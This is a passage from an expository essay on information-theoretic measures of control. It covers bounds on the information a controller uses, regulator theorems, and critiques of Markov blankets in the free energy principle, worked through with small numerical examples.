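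The correction is zero when the real policy has zero loss, and the proof is then short. In any state, the two policies differ only in how they choose an action, so the divergence between their outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between their action distributions. The average of this second divergence over the states equals the mutual information on the right side.

The best baseline policy has no more loss than the blurred policy, so it can replace the blurred policy in the bound. This weakens the bound, but the observer no longer needs to know how often the policy takes each action. The theorem keeps the distribution of states fixed, so the best baseline cannot benefit from an imaginary start in which it happens to have the answer. Such a benefit was the obstacle to using utility in the original bound.

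Someone has to go outside suitably equipped for the weather, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. If they cannot see the weather, their best policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella has infinite loss, because it never succeeds on a dry day. A policy that always succeeds must therefore use at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, the correction reduces the certificate but leaves it above zero.

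The Touchette–Lloyd bound does not show that the 99% policy uses any information here. Staying at home guarantees failure, and a certain outcome has zero entropy, so a blind policy can remove the whole bit of uncertainty about the weather. The 99% policy removes only 0.92 bits. The option of staying at home raises the entropy baseline, as opening the windows did for the thermostat, even though the 99% policy never uses it. It does not affect the goal-based baseline, because it never brings success.

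The difference is larger for a service with six equally likely faults and five possible repairs. Suppose that one repair fixes faults 1 and 2, and that each of the other four fixes one of the remaining faults. A policy that always restores the service removes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty. But if only the first five faults occur, a blind policy that always tries the repair for fault 6 always fails, which removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The Touchette–Lloyd certificate is therefore 0.26 bits. With the goal-based loss, the best blind policy tries the first repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is 2.25 bits, so the certificate is also 2.25 bits, which is exactly the information that the choice of repair carries.

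If several repairs work for the same fault, there may be no simple formula for the best baseline. The theorem comes with a procedure that gives every action equal weight, then repeatedly shifts weight toward actions that succeed where the current mixture rarely does. One round is enough in this example.

Choosing what the baseline may see also sets a boundary. Suppose the service has a status light that is red for faults 1 to 3 and green for the rest. If the analyst lets the baseline see the light, the baseline's loss and the certificate both fall to 1.25 bits. The policy behaves as before, but the analyst no longer attributes 1 bit of its information to the controller. If the baseline may read a log that names the fault, the certificate is zero. The theorem does not determine whether the light is part of the repair policy's sensing or part of the known conditions, so the analyst must decide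 on other grounds.

The list of actions can also contain information. Consider a classifier of cat and dog pictures, half of each, that can answer "cat" or "dog" or defer to an existing label that is right 99% of the time. A baseline that cannot see the picture does best by always deferring, with a loss of about 0.01 bits. A perfect classifier that never defers uses 1 bit, but comparing it with this baseline certifies only about 0.01 bits. Comparing it with a blurred version of itself, which answers "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, certifies the whole bit. The first comparison certifies less because the baseline can use labels written by someone who saw the pictures, and the analyst has counted that person's work as part of the environment.

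The guessing game gives the same result. If success means ending at 00000 and the string always ends in 1, the four-bit reader has zero loss and the best blind policy has a loss of 4 bits. The new theorem therefore certifies 4 bits, while the old one certified 3. If all 32 strings are possible, the reader almost always fails on strings that end in 0, so its loss is infinite and the new theorem certifies nothing. If the keypad does the reading, a blind player who always presses 1 succeeds on every string that ends in 1, so the new theorem again certifies nothing.

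### Regulators and models

Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, a claim that goes beyond mutual information and is known as the Good Regulator theorem. They proved a narrower result, as the blog post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains. They assumed that the regulator sees the complete state of the system, and that state and action together determine the outcome. Under these assumptions, if the regulator achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy and never randomizes unnecessarily, its action is a deterministic function of the state.

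The post extends the theorem to regulators that see only part of the state and to outcomes that involve chance. A good regulator then acts differently on two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so choosing at random between two actions with different results cannot do better than always taking the better one.

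The theorem describes the regulator's inputs and outputs. As the post points out, it implies nothing about what is inside the regulator, and in some cases a good regulator takes the same action whatever it observes. Both versions of the four-bit reader are good regulators, so the theorem holds for both boundaries, but "model" means something very different in each. With the ordinary keypad, the regulator distinguishes 16 observations and gives a different guess for each, while with the keypad that does the reading, it observes nothing and always presses 1.

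One commenter objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room without modeling anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats because the theorem's regulator never sees the outcome. The post's author conceded that the setup was a toy model and of little use for building thermostats.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, looks for a model in the regulator by a route that needs no probability distribution over states. The world W and the regulator R are two computer programs that exchange signals and produce a string of outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini compares the output with the regulator on to the output with the regulator's signal held at zero:

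Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on)

A regulator is good if Δ is positive. The amount of information that the two programs share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

which is how much shorter the description of one becomes once the other is known. Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit, and derives a limit on the probability of any particular pair:

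P(W,R | output) ≤ C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. From this, Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, world and regulator are exponentially unlikely to share much less than Δ bits.

That conclusion does not follow, because the inequality limits the probability of each pair separately and there can be many pairs. A longer guessing game provides a counterexample. Let W contain a random string of a million bits. It displays the string, waits for a guess, and outputs a million zeros if the guess is right and the string itself if it is wrong. One regulator has the string stored in its program. Another is a few lines of code that copy whatever W displays. Both produce a gap of about a million bits. The first shares a million bits with W, but the second cannot share more than the length of its short program. Since W already contains the string, the shortest description of W and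 R together is about a million bits long in both cases, so the two pairs have similar prior weight. An observer who sees the outputs with the regulator on and off has little reason to prefer the regulator with the stored string.

After reading the display, the copying regulator holds a million bits about W. M(W:R) includes them if R means the program together with its memory during the run, but not if R means only the program as written. This is the same choice of when to measure that determined how much information the one-bit device's register held.

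The approach removes some choices. It applies to a single run, so it needs no starting distribution. Unlike control theory's internal model principle, it also doesn't require dividing the world into the part that creates disturbances and the part that the regulator acts on. But W and R are separate programs from the outset. In Ruffini's thermostat example, the heater and the sensor belong to the world, the switching logic is the regulator, and "off" means that the heater is off. The analyst also has to choose an output, and Ruffini advises against one that is already simple with the regulator off. The regulator is compared only with "off", so a fixed action that forces every room to the same temperature can count as good regulation.

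How much information a policy carries about the rules of its world, as opposed to the current state, also depends on the boundary. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions in which every possible set of transition rules is equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any non-constant reward conveys exactly n log m bits about the rules, the number needed to pick out one of the mⁿ possible policies. For an environment the size of the guessing game, with 32 states and 32 possible guesses, this is 160 bits. If the keypad supplies the first four bits, only two actions remain, and an environment with 32 states and two actions gives 32 bits.

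## Simulated particles and the Markov blanket as a boundary

In the guessing game, someone had to decide where the keypad ended and the player began. Researchers who hope to avoid that decision usually use the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning with uncertain evidence.

### Parents, children and co-parents

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a closed loop. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of Pearl's examples, a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbor's cat may cause movement in the house. Movement can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Gloria and John, who live nearby, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, but John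 has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

```
burglar, cat           →  movement
movement, power surge  →  alarm
alarm                  →  Gloria phones
alarm, tinnitus        →  John phones
```

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). The blanket of "movement" is therefore burglar, cat, alarm and power surge. Someone who knows those four learns nothing more about the movement from the phone calls or the tinnitus. If M is the variable, B is its blanket and E is everything else, then I(M;E|B) = 0.

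The power surge has to be in the blanket even though surges and movement are unrelated. In a simpler example without the burglar and the cat, movement and surges each happen on one night in ten, independently, and either one always sets off the alarm. After an alarm, the chance that something moved is 53%. It drops back to 10% if the owner learns that there was a surge, and rises to 100% if the owner learns that there wasn't.

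A Markov blanket remains a blanket if we add an unnecessary variable to it, such as Gloria's call. Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* explains that Pearl called a blanket with no unnecessary variables a Markov boundary. A Markov boundary is still only a set of variables, and does not determine which side is the controller.

### Internal, sensory, active and external states

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) uses the Markov blanket to describe where a living thing ends. The blanket separates internal states from external states, and the two influence each other only through it. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states influence, and active states, which they do not. Friston suggests that in a cell, the surface is sensory and the protein filaments that support it are active.

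Internal states correspond to the controller, and external states to the controlled system. Touchette and Lloyd's model has no separate counterparts for the sensory and active states.

Later authors divide the blanket in different ways. Some count the parents of the internal states as sensory and the children of the internal states as active. If "movement" is the internal state in the alarm network, this makes the burglar and the cat sensory and the alarm active, but does not clearly classify the power surge. Under Friston's 2013 rule, all four are active because none has an external parent.

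The blanket matters to Friston because of his free energy principle. The surprise of a state is −log p, where p is the state's probability, and its long-run average is the entropy. Free energy is the surprise plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs encoded by the internal states and the correct probabilities of the external states. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. Friston argues that any system with a blanket and stable long-run statistics will appear to minimize free energy, and so will look as if it infers what is outside and acts to preserve itself. The blanket also has to last, and in his view a candle flame does not have one because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern almost at once.

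Friston's system appears to limit the entropy of its own internal and blanket states. For a thermostat, these would be the states of the switch and the sensor reading, not of the room. The external states and the variables whose entropy we measure are therefore different sets here, and anyone who applies the Touchette–Lloyd bound to a system with a Friston blanket has to choose between them.

### A soup of 128 particles

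Friston looked for Markov blankets in a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three numbers that represent its chemistry and follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Particles repel one another strongly at close range and attract weakly if their chemistry is synchronized. Drag slows them, and a pull toward the center keeps them together. Each particle's chemistry also responds to the average chemistry of those within a distance of one. A third of the particles, chosen at random, cannot influence the chemistry of others. Friston calls these closed. The simulation covers 2,048 seconds in steps of 1/512 of a second, with random disturbances throughout.

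To turn the soup into a graph, Friston took the last 256 seconds and connected two particles if they came within range at least once in that time. He recorded the connections in an adjacency matrix A, in which column i marks the children of particle i. From this he computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying B by a list that marks the internal particles finds their blanket, because A picks out their children, Aᵀ their parents and AᵀA the parents of their children.

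The internal particles have to be chosen first. Friston used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives each particle a score that is high if it has many connections to other well-connected particles. He made the eight highest-scoring particles internal. The blanket then has 38 particles, and the other 82 are external.

The eight internal particles sat close together with the blanket around them, and the active particles lay beneath the sensory ones. Friston compared the arrangement to a cell whose skeleton supports its membrane.

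Friston then tested whether the internal particles carry information about the external ones. He used the chemistry of the internal particles, from 16 seconds before to 16 seconds after each moment, to predict the movement of each external particle. For five of the 82 external particles, the prediction was better than the best result in a control analysis that reversed the external movements in time. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more such results. The probability of five or more is 0.0034. Both figures also treat the particles as independent, although neighboring particles push one another. The correlation is probably real, but as Friston acknowledges, it doesn't show whether the internal states predict external events or cause them.

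In a final test, Friston closed the active, sensory or internal particles and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. The cluster fell apart each time, but kept its shape when he closed none of them. This is better evidence that the grouping matters physically. It would be stronger if he had also closed a similar number of external particles in a separate run for comparison.

Before any blanket appeared, the modeler had chosen the laws of motion and their parameters, the range of the interactions, the 256-second window, the rule that a single contact counts as a connection, the scoring method and the number eight. Friston reports that with other parameters the soup can behave like a gas, freeze into something like a crystal or never settle down.

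The choice of eight internal particles affects where the blanket lies, as a simpler soup shows. Suppose 128 particles sit in a row and each influences only its immediate neighbors. The same scoring method selects the eight in the middle, numbers 61 to 68, and their blanket is 59, 60, 69 and 70. If we select twelve instead, those four become internal, and the blanket moves out to 57, 58, 71 and 72.

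The row also has a "skeleton" of active particles beneath its "membrane" of sensory ones. Particles 59 and 70 are sensory because they have external neighbors, while 60 and 69 have none and are active. Whenever all influences are mutual, any blanket particle that touches the internal set must be active, because if it also touched a particle outside, that particle would be a co-parent and so part of the blanket. At least part of the resemblance to a cell therefore comes from the definition. Friston also remarks that closed particles drifted to the edge of the soup and that none was ever internal. The drift is a result of the simulation, but a scoring method that rewards connections was unlikely to choose particles with no children as internal.

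### One chain with several valid blankets

One can easily build a system, without a simulation, in which the choice of blanket changes the control information. Suppose a world bit W is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Sensor S1 copies W, S2 copies S1, and S3 copies S2, and each copy is wrong 10% of the time. A motor then flips W if S3 is 1.

W → S1 → S2 → S3 → motor

Until the motor acts, each sensor is a Markov blanket between the variables on its left and those on its right. For instance, once S2 is known, S3 adds no information about the world bit W. Any nonempty combination of the three sensors also separates W from the motor, so there are seven blankets between them, of which only the three single sensors are minimal. Pearl's definition gives a unique minimal blanket only after someone has chosen the variable it surrounds. That blanket is S1 for W and S3 for the motor.

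Now let the controller consist of one of the sensors and everything to its right. C is the controller's whole state, and the information is in bits.

| Controller starts at | Chance that this sensor disagrees with W | Information about W | Information about everything outside the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| S2 | 18% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| S3 | 24.4% | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The information about W is 1 − H(e), as for the one-bit device's faulty sensor, where e is now the chance of disagreement. Later sensors add no information about W, because the controller's first sensor is a Markov blanket. In the last column, the sensors to the left of the cut have joined the controlled system, so one noisy link always separates it from the controller. An analyst who counts only the command to the motor as C gets a third pattern, 0.20 bits about W for every cut.

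The controller's information about W also depends on whether the blanket counts as part of the controller. If S1 is the blanket, a controller that includes it has 0.53 bits about W, and one that starts just inside it has 0.32 bits. Friston counts the blanket as part of the living system, but the definition of a blanket doesn't require this.

Nor do the statistics show which end of the chain is the world. Because W is a fair coin and both kinds of error are equally likely, a chain in which S3 came first and each variable copied the one on its right would produce exactly the same joint distribution. An analyst needs to know how the device works, or to intervene on it, to tell the two chains apart. (In a loop of sensors and motors, even the independence that defines a blanket can fail.)

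Friston recognized that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. He conjectured that the blankets of living things are those with the lowest entropy. In the chain, this criterion cannot choose between the sensors, since each has exactly 1 bit of entropy. If S2 were stuck at 0, the criterion would select it because its entropy would be zero, and it would be a valid blanket because no information could get past it. Friston raises a similar difficulty. A petrified stone has low entropy but does not act on its surroundings, so minimum entropy is not a sufficient criterion.

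Unlike the control information, the certified information is the same for all three cuts as long as W remains the controlled system. After the motor acts, W is 1 in 24.4% of cases, so its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.80 bits. The blind baseline is zero, as it was for the one-bit device's register, so an observer can certify the full reduction of 0.20 bits.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

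Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses two ideas, which they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a property of a statistical model, used to work out which variables one can ignore, while a Friston blanket is a boundary in the world between an agent and its surroundings. *Multiscale integration*, for example, identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its outer membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of step a reification fallacy because it treats something abstract as a concrete object. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound, but that someone who wants a Friston blanket has to add premises about the world and defend them separately.

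Bruineberg and colleagues' first piece of evidence is the simulated soup, whose Markov blanket comes from a graph that the modeler chooses. They object that Friston used only the electrochemical interactions to construct the blanket and ignored the Newtonian forces without giving a reason. Friston's paper partly answers this, since motion and chemistry share one adjacency matrix because both depend on distance. But closed particles still push their neighbors, even though the matrix has no outgoing connections for them. The objection is therefore right about the closed particles, which make up a third of the soup.

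They also apply the definition to the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the spinal neurons fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg deliberately, through a command from the brain to the same neurons. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the doctor's hammer is in the patient's blanket. Making the spinal neurons internal does not solve the problem, because the movement of the leg is then the child, and anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from another person, becomes a co-parent. Including hammers and kicks is unobjectionable in a Pearl blanket, because they help to predict the variables in question, but it is absurd to treat that blanket as the edge of a patient.

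The blanket also depends on how detailed the graph is. The hammer actually strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and a graph that includes these steps has a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who notes that there is always some cause closer to the brain than the one we have named. The available data also limit the detail, since we cannot draw a blanket around a single neuron using data from a scanner that averages over many.

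The chain has the same problem. Suppose there is a relay halfway along the wire between W and S1, and each half of the wire has the same error rate. The relay is another valid blanket, and a controller that starts there has 0.70 bits of information about W, so the same device now has one more possible answer. The figure approaches 1 bit as the starting point moves closer to W.

Some defenders of the principle reply that essentially all physical systems have blankets. *On Bayesian mechanics* makes this claim, citing results for a broad class of random systems with sparse connections, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes organisms as layers of blankets within blankets. These claims are about whether blankets exist, and they make it harder to choose a boundary. If almost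 every large system contains a blanket, finding one is little evidence that it encloses a controller.

Later simulations in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* produce such nested structures from subsystems that "believe" they are part of a blanket. The modelers specify those beliefs as expectations about how the subsystems signal to one another. The simulations show that such expectations can organize a system into layers, but they cannot show that the layers would exist in a system not given these expectations.

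### Whether one boundary is needed

The published version of the critique distinguishes three views of Markov blankets. Literalists take the mathematical object to be the physical boundary, realists take it to represent one, and instrumentalists treat it as a useful device. The journal printed the article with dozens of commentaries. *Markov blankets as boundary conditions* (2022) defends a realist position, arguing that physics in general has to distinguish a system from its environment and that the status of blankets depends on how it does so. *Nothing but a useful tool?* (2022) holds that instrumentalism is more interesting and more contentious than the critics allow. Menary and Gillett (2022) are harsher than the critique and argue that neither kind of blanket can settle where a mind ends.

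This dispute matters less for measuring control information than it might seem. A realist about the chain can regard all three sensors as real, physical boundaries and an instrumentalist can regard them as convenient fictions, but both still have to choose between the values 0.53, 0.32 and 0.20.

One of the commentaries addresses that choice more directly, arguing that a general theory of agents should not be expected to give a single boundary, and that the assumptions needed to pick one in a particular case are not arbitrary just because they come from outside the theory. This seems right. A firm that makes S3 and the motor but buys the other sensors has a good reason to start the controller at S3 and report 0.20 bits. A customer who buys the complete device has an equally good reason to report 0.53 bits. Each has a single number, but it depends on a boundary set by a contract or a parts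 list, not by the blanket. The reply works less well for comparing controllers from different makers, since one controller can seem to use more information merely because its maker counts an extra sensor as part of it. The makers would have to agree on a rule for placing the boundary before they measured anything.

Clark goes further, treating the variety of boundaries as a discovery about minds. He is answering the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who holds that the mind begins where the sensory receptors deliver their input and ends, for the most part, in the spinal cord, where its commands leave. Clark accepts that organisms have blankets but denies that these blankets pick out a unique or fixed boundary. He says that which boundary to emphasize depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

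In one of his examples, Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they became slower at reading emotional sentences. Neal and Chartrand later found the reverse when a gel increased the feedback from the face. If moving the face is part of how people process such sentences, a theorist who studies reading has a reason to include the facial muscles in the system. Someone who studies how the brain controls the face would put the same muscles outside the controller. The experiments show that the muscles make a difference, but they don't settle where the boundary goes, because variables on either side of it can make a difference.

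Boundaries can also change over time. If S1 breaks and a technician connects S2 directly to W, with the same 10% error, the measurement for a controller that starts at S2 rises from 0.32 to 0.53 bits, although none of the controller's parts has changed. We would then need to report when a measurement was made as well as which boundary it used, and an agent that moves through its surroundings could need a new boundary at every step.

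Clark's view suits someone who can report a list of numbers. For the chain, the list 0.53, 0.32, 0.20 is more informative than any one of its entries because it shows how much information each link loses. Clark's view is of little use to someone who needs a single number. Averaging the list does not help, because the mean depends on how many parts the analyst lists. It is 0.35 bits for these three parts and 0.44 bits if the analyst adds the relay.

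The smallest figure on the list is more stable. Adding detail between W and S3 cannot bring it below 0.20 bits, because the motor's command contains that much information about W and every other cut lies earlier in the chain. The figure still depends on what the analyst counts as the action. If the motor misfires one time in ten and the analyst counts its movement instead of the command, the figure falls to 0.12 bits.

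## Sensor-and-motor systems in which the Markov blanket fails

Each sensor in the chain was a Markov blanket because no part of the chain kept an earlier reading. Most controllers keep some record of what they have sensed, so their current sensors and motors may fail to separate them statistically from the world.

Suppose a world bit W is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. A sensor reads it twice, with an independent 10% chance of error each time. The controller stores the first reading in a memory M, and the second reading S is the sensor's current state. The memory has never had any contact with W except through the sensor, so one might expect S to be a blanket between them. But S alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about W, while S and M together leave 0.26. The memory therefore still carries

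I(M;W|S) = 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bits

about W for someone who already knows the current reading. If the two readings agree, W almost certainly has that value. If they disagree, the odds are even again.

An analyst who wrongly assumes that S is a blanket will also get the control information wrong. M carries 0.32 bits of information about S and 0.53 bits about W. If S were a blanket, the second figure could not exceed the first. If a motor flips W whenever M is 1, the entropy of W falls by 0.53 bits, and the blind baseline is again zero. The analyst would conclude that the device had broken the Touchette–Lloyd bound, since 0.53 is more than 0 + 0.32.

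Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) object to Markov blankets on the same grounds in *Causal blankets*. An agent can keep an old memory that doesn't affect what it currently senses or does. A Markov blanket defined at a single moment requires that this memory carry no information about the outside world beyond what the current sensors and motors reflect.

### Linear systems with noise

The failure does not require a separate memory. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, looked for blankets in linear stochastic systems, about the simplest systems that can have sensors, motors and feedback. Each variable drifts toward a resting value, responds in proportion to the variables that influence it and receives random kicks:

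dz/dt = J(z − ρ) + noise

Here z is the vector of all the variables, ρ gives their resting values, and J gives the strength of every influence. Aguilera and colleagues set the direct influences between internal and external states to zero. They also prevent external states from acting on motors and internal states from acting on sensors, as Friston's definitions require.

In the long run, the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance matrix Σ. For such a distribution, the blanket exists if and only if every entry of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ that links an internal state to an external one is zero.

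For weak influences, Aguilera and colleagues expand these entries in powers of the coupling strength. The first-order terms vanish, so a weakly coupled system looks as if it has a blanket. The second-order terms generally do not. With one variable of each kind and equal noise on all of them, the entry is proportional to

(sensor → external) × (sensor → internal) + (motor → external) × (motor → internal)

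where each arrow stands for the strength of that influence. The blanket therefore fails at this order when a sensor or motor acts on both sides at once, unless the two products happen to cancel.

A motor that moves a load and reports its own position to the controller shows why. Suppose that the position wanders at random, and that the load and the controller's internal state both follow it with strength g. Neither catches up immediately, so both depend partly on where the motor was a moment ago. Someone who knows only where the motor is now can still learn about the load from the controller's state. If all three variables have the same noise and relax at the same rate, the correlation that remains is g²/(4 + g²). In bits:

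| Strength g | Information about the load in the motor's position | Further information in the controller's state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0000045 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

At g = 0.1 the blanket is nearly perfect, but the motor has almost no effect on the load. At g = 2 the motor noticeably affects the load, but the leak is about as large as in the remembered-reading example.

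Aguilera and colleagues find some exceptions. In a one-way loop, where the world affects the sensor, the sensor the controller, the controller the motor, and the motor the world, no blanket variable acts on both the controller and the world, so the second-order terms vanish. A thermostat is roughly such a loop. With stronger couplings, higher-order terms generally make the controller and the world dependent again, even given the sensor and motor. The blanket is exact at any coupling strength if all influences are mutual and equal, because with equal noise the inverse covariance matrix is then proportional to J and has zeros in the same places. For the motor, this would mean that the load and the controller each affect it exactly as strongly as it affects them.

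The free energy principle also restricts solenoidal flow, the part of the motion that circulates without changing the long-run distribution. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that only a very narrow range of parameters meets both requirements, and that this range excludes the asymmetric interactions living things typically have with their surroundings.

"Narrow" here refers to exact blankets. Requiring a continuous quantity to equal zero excludes almost all parameter values, so the narrowness alone does not show that the leaks are large. Someone measuring control information needs to know the size of the leaks in bits, which depends on the coupling, as in the table.

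### Two models far from equilibrium

One reply to this work was that living systems are neither linear nor close to equilibrium. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) therefore measured the leak, I(internal; external | blanket), in two nonlinear models.

The first is a pair of Lorenz systems, which use the same chaotic equations as the chemistry of Friston's particles. Each system has three variables and affects the other through only one of them. These two linking variables are the supposed blanket. An earlier paper by Friston, Heins and others had found a blanket in a Gaussian approximation to this model. Aguilera and colleagues instead ran 10 million trajectories from random starts, sorted the results into 25 bins per variable and estimated how much information the two systems' other variables shared once the linking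 variables were known. The amount was clearly above zero, and it fell almost to zero when they disconnected the systems.

This comparison guards against sampling error but not against the effect of binning. A bin gives only a range for a linking variable's value, and variation within that range can make the two sides look dependent even if conditioning on the exact value would make them independent. Disconnected systems share no such variation, so the comparison cannot detect this effect. Some of the measured leak may therefore come from the binning.

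The second model, a kinetic Ising model, avoids the difficulty because it is small enough to solve exactly. It is a network of switches that each take the value +1 or −1. One switch updates at a time, with probabilities that depend on the switches connected to it. Aguilera and colleagues used six switches, again without direct connections between internal and external ones, and 10,000 random sets of connection strengths. The leak was exactly zero when connections were equally strong in both directions. Unequal strengths produced a positive leak that grew with entropy production, which measures how easily one could distinguish a film of the system from the same film played backward. The leak was especially large near the transition between ordered and disordered behavior.

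This is the stronger of the two results, and it suggests that blankets are least reliable in systems that use energy to stay away from equilibrium, as organisms do. But both models have only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether larger systems behave differently.

### Two definitions that do not imply each other

Part of the trouble is that publications on the free energy principle define a Markov blanket in two ways. The first definition requires that external states not appear in the equations of motion for internal and active states, and that internal states not appear in those for external and sensory states. The second is the usual statistical definition, applied to the long-run probabilities at a single moment. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) distinguish the two definitions and prove by counterexample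 that neither implies the other.

The motor and its load satisfy the first definition but not the second. For the reverse case, take an external and an internal variable that act on each other directly:

dE/dt = −E + kM + noise

dM/dt = −M − kE + noise

If the noise is equal, the two influences cancel in the long-run distribution, and E and M are independent at every moment, however large k is. They satisfy the second definition without any blanket states. Control information measured at a single moment is therefore zero, even though each variable constantly influences the other. But when k = π, M carries 0.33 bits of information about the value of E half a time unit later.

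In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a reply to an early version of the critique, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept that neither condition implies the other. They say the principle applies only when both hold, and concede that its early formulations did not make this explicit. To ensure that both hold, they exclude solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other.

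This is a reasonable way to repair a theorem, but it leaves out many ordinary controllers. Multiplying out the matrices in the reply shows that if the sensor and the motor do not act on each other directly, the sensor cannot act on the controller's internal state and the motor cannot act on the external state. A thermostat does not fit this form, because its sensor and boiler affect each other only through the switch and the room. Friston and colleagues mention one-way circles as an interesting exception, but their general form does not cover them.

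Some versions of the principle restrict solenoidal flow further. Biehl and colleagues prove that one such restriction, together with the condition on the equations of motion, leaves only a chain in which external states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. The sensors then affect the controller only through the motors, so they question whether "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names. The row of 128 particles had this arrangement. Friston and colleagues think this chain may be ubiquitous where interactions are short-range, and again give the cell as an example.

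### The claim that large systems almost always have blankets

Defenders of the principle also answer that the counterexamples are too small. In 2021, Friston and others proposed the sparse coupling conjecture, which states that two variables are independent given all the remaining variables if at least one of the two has no direct influence on the other. This is false as a rule for every system, because the load never moves the motor, yet their positions are correlated even given the controller's state. The conjecture is about a generic class of systems, and the question is which systems belong to it.

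Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derive an exact condition for systems with a Gaussian long-run distribution. Given the restrictions on solenoidal flow in Friston and colleagues' reply, internal and external states are independent given the blanket if and only if

Q × L = 0

where Q contains the solenoidal couplings between external and sensory states and L the statistical links between sensory and internal states. Heins and Da Costa argue that if both kinds of coupling are local, both matrices consist mostly of zeros in a large system, and any particular entry of the product is then very likely to be zero. In nonlinear systems, they also want the solenoidal coupling between two variables not to depend on a third. They leave open whether real systems meet these conditions, and so whether blankets are rare.

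Sparseness alone does not guarantee a Markov blanket, which requires every entry of the product to be zero. Suppose there are 1,000 external, 1,000 sensory and 1,000 internal variables, and each external and each internal variable has links to three sensory variables chosen at random. Any one entry is zero with a probability of about 99.1%, but about 9,000 of the million entries will not be zero, so the blanket fails. Locality has to mean that the links follow the geometry of the system, so that variables deep inside have no links to the sensory variables that outside variables also use. This is plausible for a cell, but it would have to be shown for a brain or a computer network with long-distance wiring.

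Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, claims to prove Friston's conjecture with a weaker kind of blanket. The two systems influence each other in a controlled way, but their coupling need not be strictly sparse. The argument relies on how systems behave as the number of variables becomes very large. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, uses this result to answer critics who argued that some interesting systems have no blankets. He describes a "blanket index" that is zero for a perfect blanket, grows as the system gets closer to being fully connected, and tends to zero as systems get larger.

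A score of this kind can approach zero while the leak in bits increases. In 1,000 independent copies of the remembered-reading device, each memory has leftover information about only its own world bit, so 1,000 of the million pairs of a memory and a world bit are dependent, or 0.1%. Each added copy lowers this percentage but increases the total leak, which is 211 bits for 1,000 copies. Whether a weak blanket is good enough for measuring control information therefore depends on the leak in bits, which the percentage of dependent pairs does not give.

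Even if exact blankets were common, different blankets could give different measurements. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that the number of blankets in a system grows combinatorially with the number of its components, and that the problem is worse when blankets can move. If the earlier chain had ten sensors instead of three, 1,023 sets of sensors would separate the world bit from the motor. Ten of those sets would be minimal blankets, each made of one sensor, and that sensor's information about W would range from 0.53 bits at the first to 0.008 bits at the last. An analyst may therefore have far too many exact blankets to choose from in a large system, even though a small system with feedback may have none.

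### Blankets over histories

The remembered-reading example is easy to repair by conditioning on both readings, because the memory is just a copy of the first and adds no further information about W. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) generalize this point in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely a reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the current sensor and motor states, and often a reason to expect them not to be. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the whole history of sensor and motor states.

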